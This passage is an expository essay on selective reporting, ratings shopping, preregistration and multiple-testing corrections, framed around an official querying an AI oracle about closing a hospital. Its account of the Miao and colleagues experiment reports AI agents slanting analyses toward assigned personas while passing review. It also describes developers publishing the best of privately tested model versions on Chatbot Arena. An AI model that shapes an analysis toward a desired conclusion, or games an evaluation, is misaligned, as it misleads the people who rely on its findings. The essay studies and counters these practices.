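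Gao proves a general version of this for large datasets. The sender can drop any observations but can't invent them, and the audience sees how many remain. The sender's best strategy is to trim the data until they look like a complete dataset from a better state of the world. For example, an official might ask 100 times about an unsafe hospital and get 10 "safe" answers and 90 "unsafe". The official then reports all 10 "safe" answers and keeps one "unsafe" so that the set looks complete. About 90% of the 11 reported answers are "safe", which is what an honest official would typically get from asking 11 times about a safe hospital.

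In this model, trimming shrinks the dataset, so an official who wanted to show 100 answers in the same proportions would need about 900 queries. Senders with large datasets therefore gain, while those with little data, or with a good case and nothing to hide, lose out because the audience is sceptical. The need for extra data limits trimming in clinical trials or sales records, since few senders have nine times as much data as they show, but 900 chatbot queries may cost very little.

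The doubt can hurt the searcher too. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment and reports its result, but may then run more in secret and reveal only some of the results. In an example based on theirs, the council keeps the hospital open if it thinks the chance that closure is safe is below a third, closes part of it between a third and two thirds, and closes all of it above that. After a public query, the council puts the chance at one half, so it is ready to close part of the hospital. The official then has a reason to find out the truth privately and reveal it only if closure is safe, because at worst the council's estimate stays at one half.

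But the council can anticipate this. If it receives nothing more after the public query, it will suspect that the official ran further queries and got unfavorable answers, and its confidence will drop below one half. Dai and colleagues prove that a sender always does worse than one who could credibly promise to stop if the audience is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender could gain from running them after the best public experiment. An official with nothing to hide would therefore benefit from a query limit that the council can verify.

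If there is a limit on the number of experiments, the sender can show that no results were withheld by using up the remaining experiments on things that reveal nothing and disclosing every result. An official whose only access to the oracle was an account with 20 queries could ask about the hospital once, use the other 19 queries to ask about the weather, and hand over all 20 replies. This doesn't work if the official could have opened a second account.

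A weaker rule is to require anyone who discloses a result to also disclose all the earlier ones. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, analyses a rule of this kind for a sender who can prove that each result is genuine but not that the set is complete. Sharing a chat transcript comes close to following this rule, because readers can see everything that came before the answer in that conversation. But they can't see other conversations, so a transcript that opens with an unqualified "safe" looks the same whether it was the official's first chat or the twentieth.

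### Rating shopping

Credit ratings are the closest economic parallel to an official with several oracles. A company that sells bonds or other debt pays an agency to rate how likely investors are to get their money back. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a seller who can look at several agencies' ratings and publish only the most favourable. Each agency's rating is an unbiased forecast, but the published ratings are too high on average because the seller selected them for being high.

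Ratings are inflated more when the agencies disagree more. If two agencies make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of σ, the better of their two ratings is too high by 0.56σ on average. With three agencies this rises to 0.85σ, and with five to 1.16σ, so more competition among honest raters makes the published ratings worse. If a second rating costs as much as the seller would gain from a rating 0.2 steps higher, it is worth buying only when σ is more than about 0.35 steps. It isn't worth the fee for a simple asset on which the agencies nearly agree.

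This threshold is central to Skreta and Veldkamp's account of the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Sellers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, and for most of that time upgrades were more common than downgrades, so the conflict of interest alone can't explain why ratings became inflated when they did. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that the assets became more complex and agencies began to disagree more about them, which gave sellers a new reason to shop for ratings.

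The same reasoning suggests that questions to an oracle are most exposed to shopping when the answers are likely to vary. Whether a town can safely lose its hospital is like a complex asset in this respect, while nobody gains by shopping for the boiling point of water. Since one more answer costs almost nothing, even a small amount of disagreement makes shopping worthwhile.

The obvious remedy is to make sellers disclose every rating they obtained. By the unravelling argument, disclosing which agencies they approached might be enough, since investors who know that a rating exists will assume the worst if they don't see it. A handful of agencies rate most debt, so an investor who sees one rating can at least ask about the others. The council lacks this advantage because nobody could list all of an official's chats.

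How well legal duties to disclose work also depends on how well they are enforced. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report their results within a year. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 trials due to report in 2018 and 2019, which found that 40.9% did so on time.

### Whether expert review can detect selection

A council that can't see the search might ask an expert to examine the result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested how much this would help when an AI agent has carried out the analysis. They chose four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for welfare programmes, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, such as a scientist who favours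 stricter immigration laws and one who favours looser ones. Both personas received the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously.

Each agent ran on Claude Code and fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, and it could see the results of earlier rounds. It then chose one of the 100 models as its finding. Twenty agents worked under each persona on each question, which produced 160 reports.

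The reports matched the personas on all four questions. The immigration question had a human benchmark, because 42 research teams with known views had already analysed the same survey data. The teams estimated how much support for welfare programmes changes with each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, and the average estimates of pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 percentage points. The gap between the two groups of agents was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap before rounding. The agents differed more than the humans in the statistical strength of their results. The average Z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error, differed by 5.7 between the two groups of agents, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

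Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to remove any real connection with attitudes to welfare. The personas still produced opposite findings, with a gap of 0.8 points. Because the shuffled data contained no real effect to find, this gap must have come from the agents' choices.

According to the logs, the opposing agents got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between them grew each round as they tried different kinds of model, and it widened again at the end, when each agent picked a finding that suited its persona better than its average model did. Both the exploration and the final choice contributed substantially to the gap on every question. In one case, two agents saw almost the same negative estimate and responded in ways that would each look reasonable in a published paper. The anti-immigration agent took the estimate as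 evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them.

These results seem to conflict with the studies of Bertran and colleagues and of Alizadeh and colleagues, in which stating a belief had little effect on agents but ordering them to find support for it had a large one. The set-up probably explains much of the difference. The agents in the new experiment had 100 models to choose from, and the prompt told them at the start of every round to recall their perspective. The personas also said that the scientist approached the analysis from that perspective and trusted their own judgement about which findings were credible. No prompt asked for a particular result, but these instructions are a stronger push than a belief mentioned once.

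Most reports passed review. An AI reviewer built on a different company's model checked for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy, and passed 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%. The gaps described above come only from reports that passed this check. People with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged a sample of 40, with three people assigned to each analysis, without knowing that an AI agent had produced them. At least two of the three passed the analysis in 31 of the 40 cases, or 78%.

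The human figure is less reliable than it looks. Individual reviewers passed 69% of the analyses on average, and they often disagreed about which ones to fail. Their agreement was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the analyses that passed may well have had serious flaws. More importantly for the council, the AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ detectably between opposing personas. If a report is about as likely to pass whichever conclusion it supports, the council can't use a pass to decide which conclusion to believe. The reviewers judged whether an analysis was defensible, and they had no way of knowing about the other 99.

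One run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so all 160 reports would have cost about $270. An official who wanted a defensible analysis in favour of closure could afford to commission several and discard the ones they didn't like.

An attentive reader can still learn something from the analysis choices that a report discloses. Miao and colleagues pooled the models fitted by the immigration agents, including some with a neutral persona, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. Models that measured immigration by the share of residents born abroad tended strongly to give negative estimates, while models that used recent migration flows tended to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using flows. A program given only a description of each model's choices could predict the sign of its result well. If given one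 positive and one negative analysis at random, it would rank them correctly 92% of the time.

A reader who knows which way each choice shifts the result can notice when all the choices in a report shift it the same way. Someone first has to run the alternatives to learn those directions, which cost about $100 for this question. The m-value, which Miao and colleagues compute from the same pool of models, measures how unusual a reported result is among defensible analyses.

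### Publishing the best of several scores

AI developers can also report selectively when they publish test results. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site allowed a small group of developers to test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. The paper names Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries in the period it covers.

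In the paper's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A 100-point lead on the usual scale for such rankings means winning about 64% of direct comparisons. The researchers also submitted several versions of models to the real site and found that a developer could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

How much of such a gain is misleading depends on why the scores differ. If ten versions differ in quality, a developer that tests them all and releases the best has made a better product, and part of the higher score is deserved. If the versions are identical, the whole gain is luck, another case of the winner's curse. The experiment with identical versions is therefore more informative, because differences in quality can't explain its result. A leaderboard could keep the benefits of private testing and remove the luck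 by discarding the votes from the test phase and scoring the released version on new ones.

Opening private testing to every developer would make the ranking fairer to developers, but people using the ranking to choose a model would still need to know how many versions each developer had tested. They would need to know this even if every developer had tested ten versions and published the best.

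## Committing to the question in advance

An audience that can't find out how many answers a user has collected can ask the user to commit to a question before collecting any. Scientists call this preregistration when they publish a dated plan for their question and analysis before anyone can see the results. Suppose doctors register that they will judge a heart drug by deaths within five years. No patient has taken the drug yet, so nobody knows which outcome will look best. If the trial later finds fewer strokes but just as many deaths, readers can look up the plan and see that the doctors had not planned to judge the drug by strokes.

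The date on a preregistered plan is useful only if the data were collected afterward. A researcher who already has the data may have run the analysis before registering the plan. Preregistration also doesn't change a test's ordinary false-positive rate.

### Registrations, plans and registered reports

Commitments differ in how much they fix. A basic registration often states little more than that a study will take place, while a pre-analysis plan sets out which hypotheses the researchers will test and how (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, 2022). A researcher who registers a study of "the effects of hospital closure on health" can still choose whether to count deaths within 30 days or within 90. A plan that names the outcome, the patients to leave out and the statistical model removes that choice.

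In a registered report, journal reviewers examine the study plan before the researchers collect any data. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, which removes much of the motive for p-hacking. Once the plan is accepted, the researchers can make only minor changes to it, with the editor's approval. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to the guide *Practical routes to preregistration*.

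### Whether commitment changes the results

If p-hacking is common and commitment prevents it, researchers who commit should confirm their predictions less often. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) checked this in large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. None of the trials published before 2000 had registered their outcomes in advance, and all of the later ones had. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared registered reports in psychology with a random sample of ordinary articles. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues) matched studies that had earned a badge or prize for preregistration with similar unregistered ones. Two newer comparisons cover sports science (*The Uptake of Preregistration*, Bennett,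 Blake and colleagues, 2026) and parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic powers (*Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt, 2026).

| Comparison | Form of commitment | Positive results with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and Irvin, heart trials | Registered outcomes | 8% of 25 | 57% of 30 |
| Scheel and colleagues, psychology | Registered report | 44% of 71 | 96% of 152 |
| Van den Akker and colleagues, psychology | Registration, mostly unreviewed | about 68% | about 68% |
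| Bennett and colleagues, sports science | Registration, mostly unreviewed | 45.5% of 134 | 56.7% of 1,072 |
| Wiseman and Watt, parapsychology | Registration that experts review | 16% of 100 | 46.6% of 204 |

All five comparisons are observational. Nobody assigned researchers to register at random, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

The heart trials are the best clue to how registration might work. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the registered one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, between 48% and 56% of these trials could have reported a benefit, close to the 57% that did before 2000. But registration began for all the trials at once, and other things had changed too. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show an advantage,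 and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin accept that their design can't establish the cause.

The gap of 52 percentage points in psychology also has several possible causes. Registered reports prevent p-hacking, but they also stop journals from turning down studies for finding nothing. Researchers may also prefer the format for ideas they doubt, because publication doesn't depend on the idea being right.

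Parapsychology is a useful test because most scientists think there is nothing to find. If they are right, every positive result is an error, and careful tests at the 5% level should produce positive results about 5% of the time. The rate was far higher in the unregistered studies, and it was still 16% in the registered ones. Wiseman and Watt note that registered experiments can have other flaws, such as participants picking up the answer from accidental cues. The registry is also incomplete, since eight of its 53 confirmatory studies had not yet returned results and researchers had abandoned five more. Watt helped to set up the registry, so the evaluation is not independent.

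The badge-winning psychology studies are the main evidence against an effect of committing in advance, since they had no fewer significant results than the studies they were matched with, and their effects were no smaller. But their samples were larger, averaging 960 participants compared with 537. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could have offset a drop in false positives, but the comparison can't show whether this happened.

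Wiseman and Watt suggest that registries work only when somebody checks the plans. Reviewers at the parapsychology registry asked for changes to almost every plan, and researchers can't withdraw a plan once testing has begun. Most psychology registries rely on researchers to check themselves.

Brodeur and colleagues found something similar in economics, using 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials. If researchers p-hack, unusually many results should fall just above the threshold for significance and unusually few just below it. The share of results near the threshold that were significant was about the same for registered and unregistered trials. Among registered trials, that share was about 10 percentage points lower for those that also had a complete pre-analysis plan. Journals also appeared to favour significant results less when there was a plan. They were an estimated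 1.38 times as likely to publish a significant result as an insignificant one when there was a plan, compared with 2.09 times when there was none.

This study counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered before it ended, so some authors could have seen early data before registering. Only 29 articles met the stricter standard of registration before the trial began. Economists who write complete plans may also be more careful in general.

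### When researchers depart from the plan

A plan constrains a researcher only if somebody compares it with the finished paper. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, made this comparison for early preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*. They set aside 11 of 38 plans because they couldn't identify the final version or because the plan lacked basic details. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 each failed to fully disclose at least one departure, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants.

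Departing from a plan isn't necessarily misconduct. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake and reported the error. But changing which participants are included is also a standard way to p-hack, and readers can't judge a change they don't know about. Changing the hypothesis is more basic, and it was common in the sports science papers. Of 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis, 93 had originally registered a different hypothesis or none.

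Medicine has a similar problem despite its longer experience with registration. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combines data on more than 6,000 studies, nearly all clinical, and estimates that 29% to 37% had a main outcome that differed from the registered one. Many of the underlying articles didn't record whether authors had disclosed the change, so the share of hidden changes is unknown. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) treats departures from a plan as selective reporting and adjusts the statistics to account for them.

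The best-known failure involved a paper about good research practice. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2024) reported that 86% of attempts to replicate 16 new findings had succeeded, and credited practices that included preregistration. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, after a critique by Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer led to an investigation of more than seven months. According to the retraction notice, quoted by Jessica (2024) in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the authors had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although they stated in the article that they had. They also chose outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, according to the notice.

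A large team that included prominent advocates of preregistration published an inaccurate claim about its own plan, and the journal's reviewers didn't catch it. The retraction doesn't mean that the 16 findings were false, but the error is why a council that receives a "preregistered" answer from an oracle should read the plan.

### Why an oracle defeats ordinary preregistration

All these forms of commitment work only if the researcher commits before the results exist. An official with a chatbot can generate answers in private, choose a question that gives the answer they want, and then register that question.

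How much this private practice helps depends on why the oracle's answers vary. Suppose the official has ten wordings of the hospital question. The oracle wrongly answers "safe" 2% of the time with nine of them and 82% of the time with the tenth, so the average is again 10%. An official who registers one wording at random and asks once has a 10% chance of hearing "safe". If the official first tries all ten repeatedly and registers the tenth, the chance is 82%. Either way, the council sees an honest report of a dated plan, one question and one answer.

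Requiring more samples makes this worse. If the plan requires ten replies to the registered wording and counts closure as safe when at least six are "safe", the official succeeds 98% of the time. But ordinary preregistration does stop pure resampling. If all ten wordings had the same 10% chance of producing "safe", the official would learn nothing useful from practising, and the registered question would still produce "safe" only 10% of the time.

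Experiments on AI systems have the same weakness. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, people's tendency to shift an estimate towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong movement away from the number. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that happened to agree and present their agreement as evidence that the effect is robust.

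Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because cost no longer limits how many versions people try. This is a reply to the economist John Horton and his coauthors, who doubted in 2023 that preregistration has any benefit when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". Vaccaro's template asks researchers to register the exact model version and the full text of every prompt. They must also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether those trials shaped the hypothesis.

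With this disclosure, the council would know if an official had tried ten wordings and could ask about the other answers. But it relies on the official's honesty. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier. That argument is more convincing for a scientist whose colleagues can ask for the logs than for an official with a private chatbot account.

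### Preregistering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues restore the missing condition by having researchers commit to a model that nobody can use yet. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Develop the procedure on current models, trying as many versions as necessary.
2. Register the final version, including prompts, settings, data and statistical test, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
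3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered procedure on that model and report the result.

The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new release qualifies. It might name model families and set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. The plan should also say what counts as an unusable answer and how many would disqualify a model, so that the researcher moves on to the next one.

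The protocol allows any amount of private searching in the first step. It works to the extent that a configuration chosen for its effect on one model does not have the same effect on the next.

To test this, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks in which any reported effect had to be false. In the first, models labelled 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the researchers assumed AI wrote none of them and counted a configuration as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% as AI. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower in about half the pairs, and a configuration counted as a hack if it chose the second day in at least 53% of them.

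They ran 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. Some configurations slanted the prompt, for example by hinting that polished writing suggests AI, while others changed only the settings or presented ten items at once. For every hack, they checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model released.

| Test | Hacks on one model | Failed on the next | Share stopped (95% interval) |
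|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% (54% to 88%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% (58% to 84%) |
| Preregistered run, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 85.7% (49% to 97%) |

The last row, which overlaps with the other two, comes from the researchers following their own protocol. They registered the protocol on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had hacked GPT 5.4, the most recent model before Grok 4.20, and only one of them also worked on Grok 4.20. That result agrees with the others but is too small to add much precision.

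A strategic user does somewhat better. Thomas and colleagues simulated one user who registers the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model, and another who registers the configuration that has worked most often so far. The protocol still stopped at least 60% of hacks in every case. It stopped at least half when they analyzed each company's models separately, although some of those groups were very small.

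The protocol didn't seem to hide real effects. When the researchers resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, measuring with the next model detected the difference about as reliably as measuring again with the same model. The wait was also short. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days (mean 14.5) for the next eligible model.

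### How strong the evidence for the protocol is

The share of hacks that failed on the next model is hard to interpret without knowing how often an arbitrary configuration would have counted as a hack. In the published results, about 12% of usable combinations of model and configuration counted as hacks in the peer-review task, and 24% did in the food-diary task. Hacks carried over to the next model 26% of the time in the peer-review task and 27% of the time in the food-diary task. A configuration that had worked once was therefore about twice as likely as an arbitrary one to work on the next model in the peer-review task, but only slightly more likely in the food-diary task.

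The threshold probably explains the food-diary result. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would have a 31% chance of choosing the second day at least 53 times, so many of the 44 hacks may have been luck. Thomas and colleagues set the threshold low so that small shifts would count, and they note that a result becomes statistically significant only at 59%. Only two of the 44 hacks reached that level, and neither did so on the next model. The protocol stops lucky results well, but this task provides little evidence about whether it stops strong hacks. Thomas and colleagues also tried other thresholds, and the protocol still stopped most hacks unless the threshold was very low.

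In the peer-review task, presenting ten reviews at once made Claude Opus 4.6 label 3% of them as AI, just enough to count as a hack. On the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same configuration produced 13%. A researcher who had registered that configuration would have got a much more striking false result than the one they had found privately. Several of the 23 hacks were near-copies of each other, such as the same batch of ten with slightly different settings, so the real uncertainty is larger than the interval in the table shows.

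Waiting without committing gives much less protection. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations, and a user who is free to search can try many more. Secretly registering several hacks also weakens the protection. If each has an independent 27% chance of carrying over, a user who registers five has a 79% chance that at least one will work. Some registries block near-duplicates or eventually make every plan public, but a user could spread plans across several registries.

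Finally, the protocol can't remove errors that successive models share, and an official who has found one can register the question with confidence.

### A commitment for the hospital question

The council could require a commitment of this kind before it accepts an oracle's answer about the hospital. The plan should settle every choice that the official could otherwise make after seeing a reply:

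| What to fix | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Ten versions of the question, with the same attached documents | Rewording after an unwelcome answer |
| Model | The first general-purpose model that any of three named companies releases after the plan's date | Practising on the model, or switching to another |
| Number of samples | One reply to each wording | Asking again |
| Decision rule | Closure counts as safe if at least six replies say so; a refusal counts as "unsafe" | Reinterpreting mixed replies |
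| Reporting | A council clerk asks the questions and circulates all ten replies | Rerunning the plan in private and showing the best set |

Asking ten different wordings protects the council better than asking one wording ten times. In the earlier example, one wording in ten produces "safe" 82% of the time and the rest produce it 2% of the time. If the council picks one wording at random and asks it ten times, its verdict will be wrong about 10% of the time, because it will sometimes pick the bad wording and get the same mistake repeatedly. If it asks each wording once, the chance of six or more "safe" replies is less than one in a million. This assumes that errors are independent across wordings, so an error shared by all of them would still make the verdict wrong.

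Vaccaro likewise recommends that researchers who want to show that an experimental result holds across prompts or models list them all in advance and report the result for each. The council should also help write the list, since an official who wrote all ten wordings could slant them in the same direction.

The rule about the model still helps if the official insists on a single favourite wording. With the worst wording and ten replies from a familiar model, the official gets a false "safe" verdict 98% of the time. That rate falls to roughly a quarter with the next model, if the wording's quirk carries over about as often as the hacks did in the experiments. This is still more than twice the error rate of an honest official who asks once.

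The council can go further and treat the plan like a registered report. It would review the questions before the model exists and agree on what it would do if the verdict were "safe" or "unsafe". Opponents of closure could object to a loaded question at this stage, when nobody knows which side the objection will help. The review is also the best chance to catch a choice the official made before writing anything down. For example, if the official planned to ask only about the harm that looks least worrying, the council can add questions about the other harms.

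Plans also need to allow for surprises. Vaccaro's template lets researchers specify in advance how they will respond to problems, so the council's plan might include backup wordings in case the model refuses to answer more than three of the questions. If something happens that the plan doesn't cover, such as the main road to the next hospital closing, the council can ask a new question, as long as it keeps the first ten replies on file.

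## Correcting for the number of questions asked

Committing in advance limits which questions a user can ask, while a statistical correction lets the user ask more but requires stronger evidence as the number of questions grows. Nearly every such correction needs a full count of what the user tried, which a selective user doesn't want to give.

### Raising the standard for each test

Suppose the official has an AI agent test 20 possible benefits of closing hospitals, and none of them is real. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false positives is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the official has a 64% chance of getting at least one false benefit to report.

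The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 p-values has to fall below 0.25%. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false positive is at most 20 × 0.25%, or 5%. This holds no matter how the tests are correlated.

Correcting for the number of questions asked makes real effects easier to miss. The table shows this for an effect that a single test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

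| Number of tests | Threshold for each | Chance of detecting the effect | Data needed to get back to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | the original amount |
| 20 | 0.25% | 41% | 1.9 times as much |
| 100 | 0.05% | 25% | 2.4 times |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 4% | 3.7 times |

The last column grows slowly, so a council that can't count the official's tests but is sure there were fewer than 10,000 could correct for 10,000 and still get a useful result from a large enough set of hospital records. But guessing too low is dangerous. If the council corrects for 20 tests when the official ran 200, the chance of a false positive is 39%.

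Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a more lenient correction in 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of accepted results that are false. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/20, the second with 2 × 5%/20, and so on. The researcher then accepts the last result whose p-value is below its threshold, along with all the results before it. Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.7%, 0.9% and 3%, and the rest are above 5%. Five results are significant without correction, one with Bonferroni, and four with Benjamini–Hochberg.

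The procedure guarantees that, on average, no more than 5% of accepted results are false, provided the tests are independent or correlated in certain positive ways. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of ten years of reform in statistics, lists a 2022 variant called e-BH that works however the tests are correlated.

The guarantee covers the whole list of accepted results, so an official who reports only one of them can pick a false one. The official can also pad the list with hypotheses that are obviously true. If 19 of the 20 hypotheses are padding and have tiny p-values, the threshold for the twentieth is 20 × 5%/20 = 5%, the same as with no correction.

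An official who wants to find no harm can also exploit a Bonferroni correction by padding the list of outcomes. Suppose closures raise death rates, and one test would detect this 80% of the time. Adding 19 irrelevant outcomes and correcting for all 20 lowers that chance to 41%. If the test misses the rise, the official can truthfully report that no harm reached significance. The council can protect itself by reversing the burden of proof. As *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* explains, researchers who want to claim that an effect is negligible first have to state what size of effect would be too small to matter. The official would then have to show that any rise in deaths is below that size, and weak evidence would count against closure.

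### Testing while the user keeps asking

The Bonferroni correction requires the number of tests, but a user who decides after each answer whether to ask again may not know that number in advance. E-values are made for this situation. In *E-values as statistical evidence*, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) define an e-value as the observed value of a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis (here, that closure is unsafe) is true. They explain it as the payoff of a $1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet makes no money on average, so large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis.

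A bettor who starts with $1 and reinvests everything after each round ends up with the product of the payoffs. By a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that this product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the betting goes on. To reject the null hypothesis at α = 5%, the bettor has to turn the $1 into $20. Checking after every round therefore keeps the false-positive rate at or below α, whereas repeated checks of an ordinary p-value raised it to 22% in one of Simmons and colleagues' simulations.

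In the hospital example, each query has a 10% chance of returning "safe" if closure is unsafe and a 90% chance if it is safe. A suitable $1 bet pays $9 for "safe" and 11 cents for "unsafe", which averages $1 if closure is unsafe. Each "safe" multiplies the money by nine and each "unsafe" divides it by nine, so the official needs two more "safe" answers than "unsafe" ones to pass $20. If closure is unsafe, the chance of ever reaching that lead is one in 81, or 1.2%, compared with 11% under the looser rule of stopping as soon as "safe" is one answer ahead. If closure is safe, the official reaches the two-answer lead after 2.5 queries on average.

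Under this method, the bettor in *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) may stop, continue or switch to a different experiment in the next round. The official could therefore reword the question or change the model between queries, as long as the terms of each bet are fixed before the answer arrives and every new configuration still has an error rate of at most 10%. *Safe Testing* (2019) also covers researchers who look at one complete batch of data before deciding whether to collect another.

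But every bet, including the losing ones, has to stay in the product. Chugg and colleagues warn that separately valid e-values give no protection when someone can stop at the largest. The best of 20 separate $1 bets on the hospital pays $7.92 on average, although each bet alone pays an average of $1.

Shared errors also break the guarantee. Suppose the oracle always answers "safe" about one unsafe hospital in ten and never about the others. After one "safe", the next is certain, so the second bet is no longer fair, and the official reaches $81 for 10% of unsafe hospitals. Averaging the payoffs instead of multiplying them is valid under any correlation, because the average of several e-values is also an e-value. With these bets, though, the average can never exceed $9. That limit is appropriate because the oracle is always wrong about the same 10% of unsafe hospitals, and asking it again cannot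 reduce that error rate.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Users also choose questions based on earlier answers, so they could have asked many more questions than they did. Ten yes-or-no answers can come in 1,024 different sequences, and a user might have asked a different eleventh question after each. A Bonferroni correction for the eleventh question would have to cover all 1,024 possible questions.

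In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the danger with simulated data. They created 20,000 records with 10,000 measurements each and labelled every record by a coin toss, so no method could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. Half the records were a training set, and the rest were a holdout set, which researchers normally keep aside to check their results. A simulated analyst picked measurements that correlated with the labels in both halves and combined 500 of them into a predictor. It appeared to be over 63% accurate on the holdout set, because the analyst had already used that set to choose the measurements.

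Their solution, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can do anything with the training set, and submits each finding to the program for checking:

1. The program compares the result in the training set with the result in the holdout set.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the finding held up.
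3. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout result with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The analyst learns too little about the holdout set for its quirks to guide the next question. In the coin-toss experiment, the program's accuracy figures stayed within 4 points of the true values, which was its tolerance. In a second experiment, where 20 of the measurements were related to the label, the analyst still found a good predictor.

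The number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the number of records, as long as few of the questions draw on its budget. The budget can grow only with roughly the square of the number of records. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) presents this limit as a weakness of the method and proposes an alternative for confirming findings before publication. Dwork and colleagues also cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer more questions than roughly the square of the number of records if the person asking knows the true distribution and is trying to cause errors.

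The guarantee also requires a lot of data. By an ordinary calculation, about 1,700 records are enough to answer 100 questions fixed in advance, all to within 5 percentage points and with 95% confidence. For 100 questions chosen as the answers come in, with a budget of ten, the formula in Dwork and colleagues' theorem gives about 55 million. They didn't intend the proof's constants for direct use. In their experiment, 10,000 holdout records were enough with looser settings, but the proof doesn't cover those settings.

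For the hospital question, a health authority could release half its records and keep the rest behind such a program. The official could then consult any number of AI agents about the released half. Opening a second account would not increase the budget, which is tied to the data rather than the user. The arrangement fails if the official already has a copy of the other half.

### Correcting the estimate for the winner

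Sometimes the council has to look at the option that came out best, and needs to know how good it really is. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) starts with a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites in the United States. The programme had little effect at 12 of them, but in San Jose it raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. When the government tried to copy the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, earnings fell by an estimated $1,135.

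The winner's curse was an obvious possible explanation. In simulations that resembled the original trial, the estimate for the best site was too high nearly 90% of the time, typically by almost $2,000. The usual 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, did so less than 82% of the time.

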